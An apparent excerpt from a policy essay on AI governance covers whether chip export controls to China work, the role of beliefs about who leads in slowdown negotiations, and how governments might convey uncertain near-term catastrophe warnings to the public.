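**Export controls.** The published gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to whether limits on chip sales work. Suppose China would be six months behind without controls and nine months behind with them. The benefit of controls is then three months, which no index of current models can measure. Officials need to estimate what Chinese companies would do with more chips and how fast China would replace American chips with its own. Assuming the worst supports controls if the worst case is a rapid Chinese advance with American chips,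 but it may not if the worst case is a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

In talks about a slowdown, each side's beliefs matter most at the start, because a government will ask for more if it thinks it is about to take the lead than if it thinks it is falling behind. Amodei supports export controls partly because he thinks they let democracies negotiate AI safety agreements from a position of strength. That works only if China's leaders also believe they are behind. Once the two sides agree in principle, they need a measurement that both can check, because neither can verify what the other believes.

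**Preparing the public.** Officials can plan for an unlikely disaster without telling people to expect one. In autumn 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls such a short timescale an outlier and reports that most people in the AI safety community think risks this extreme are more likely to be a few years away. A government could reasonably use Christiano's warning to test its emergency plans now, but it should tell the public the range of estimates and how uncertain they are, because people who have heard a worst case presented as a forecast may ignore the next warning.
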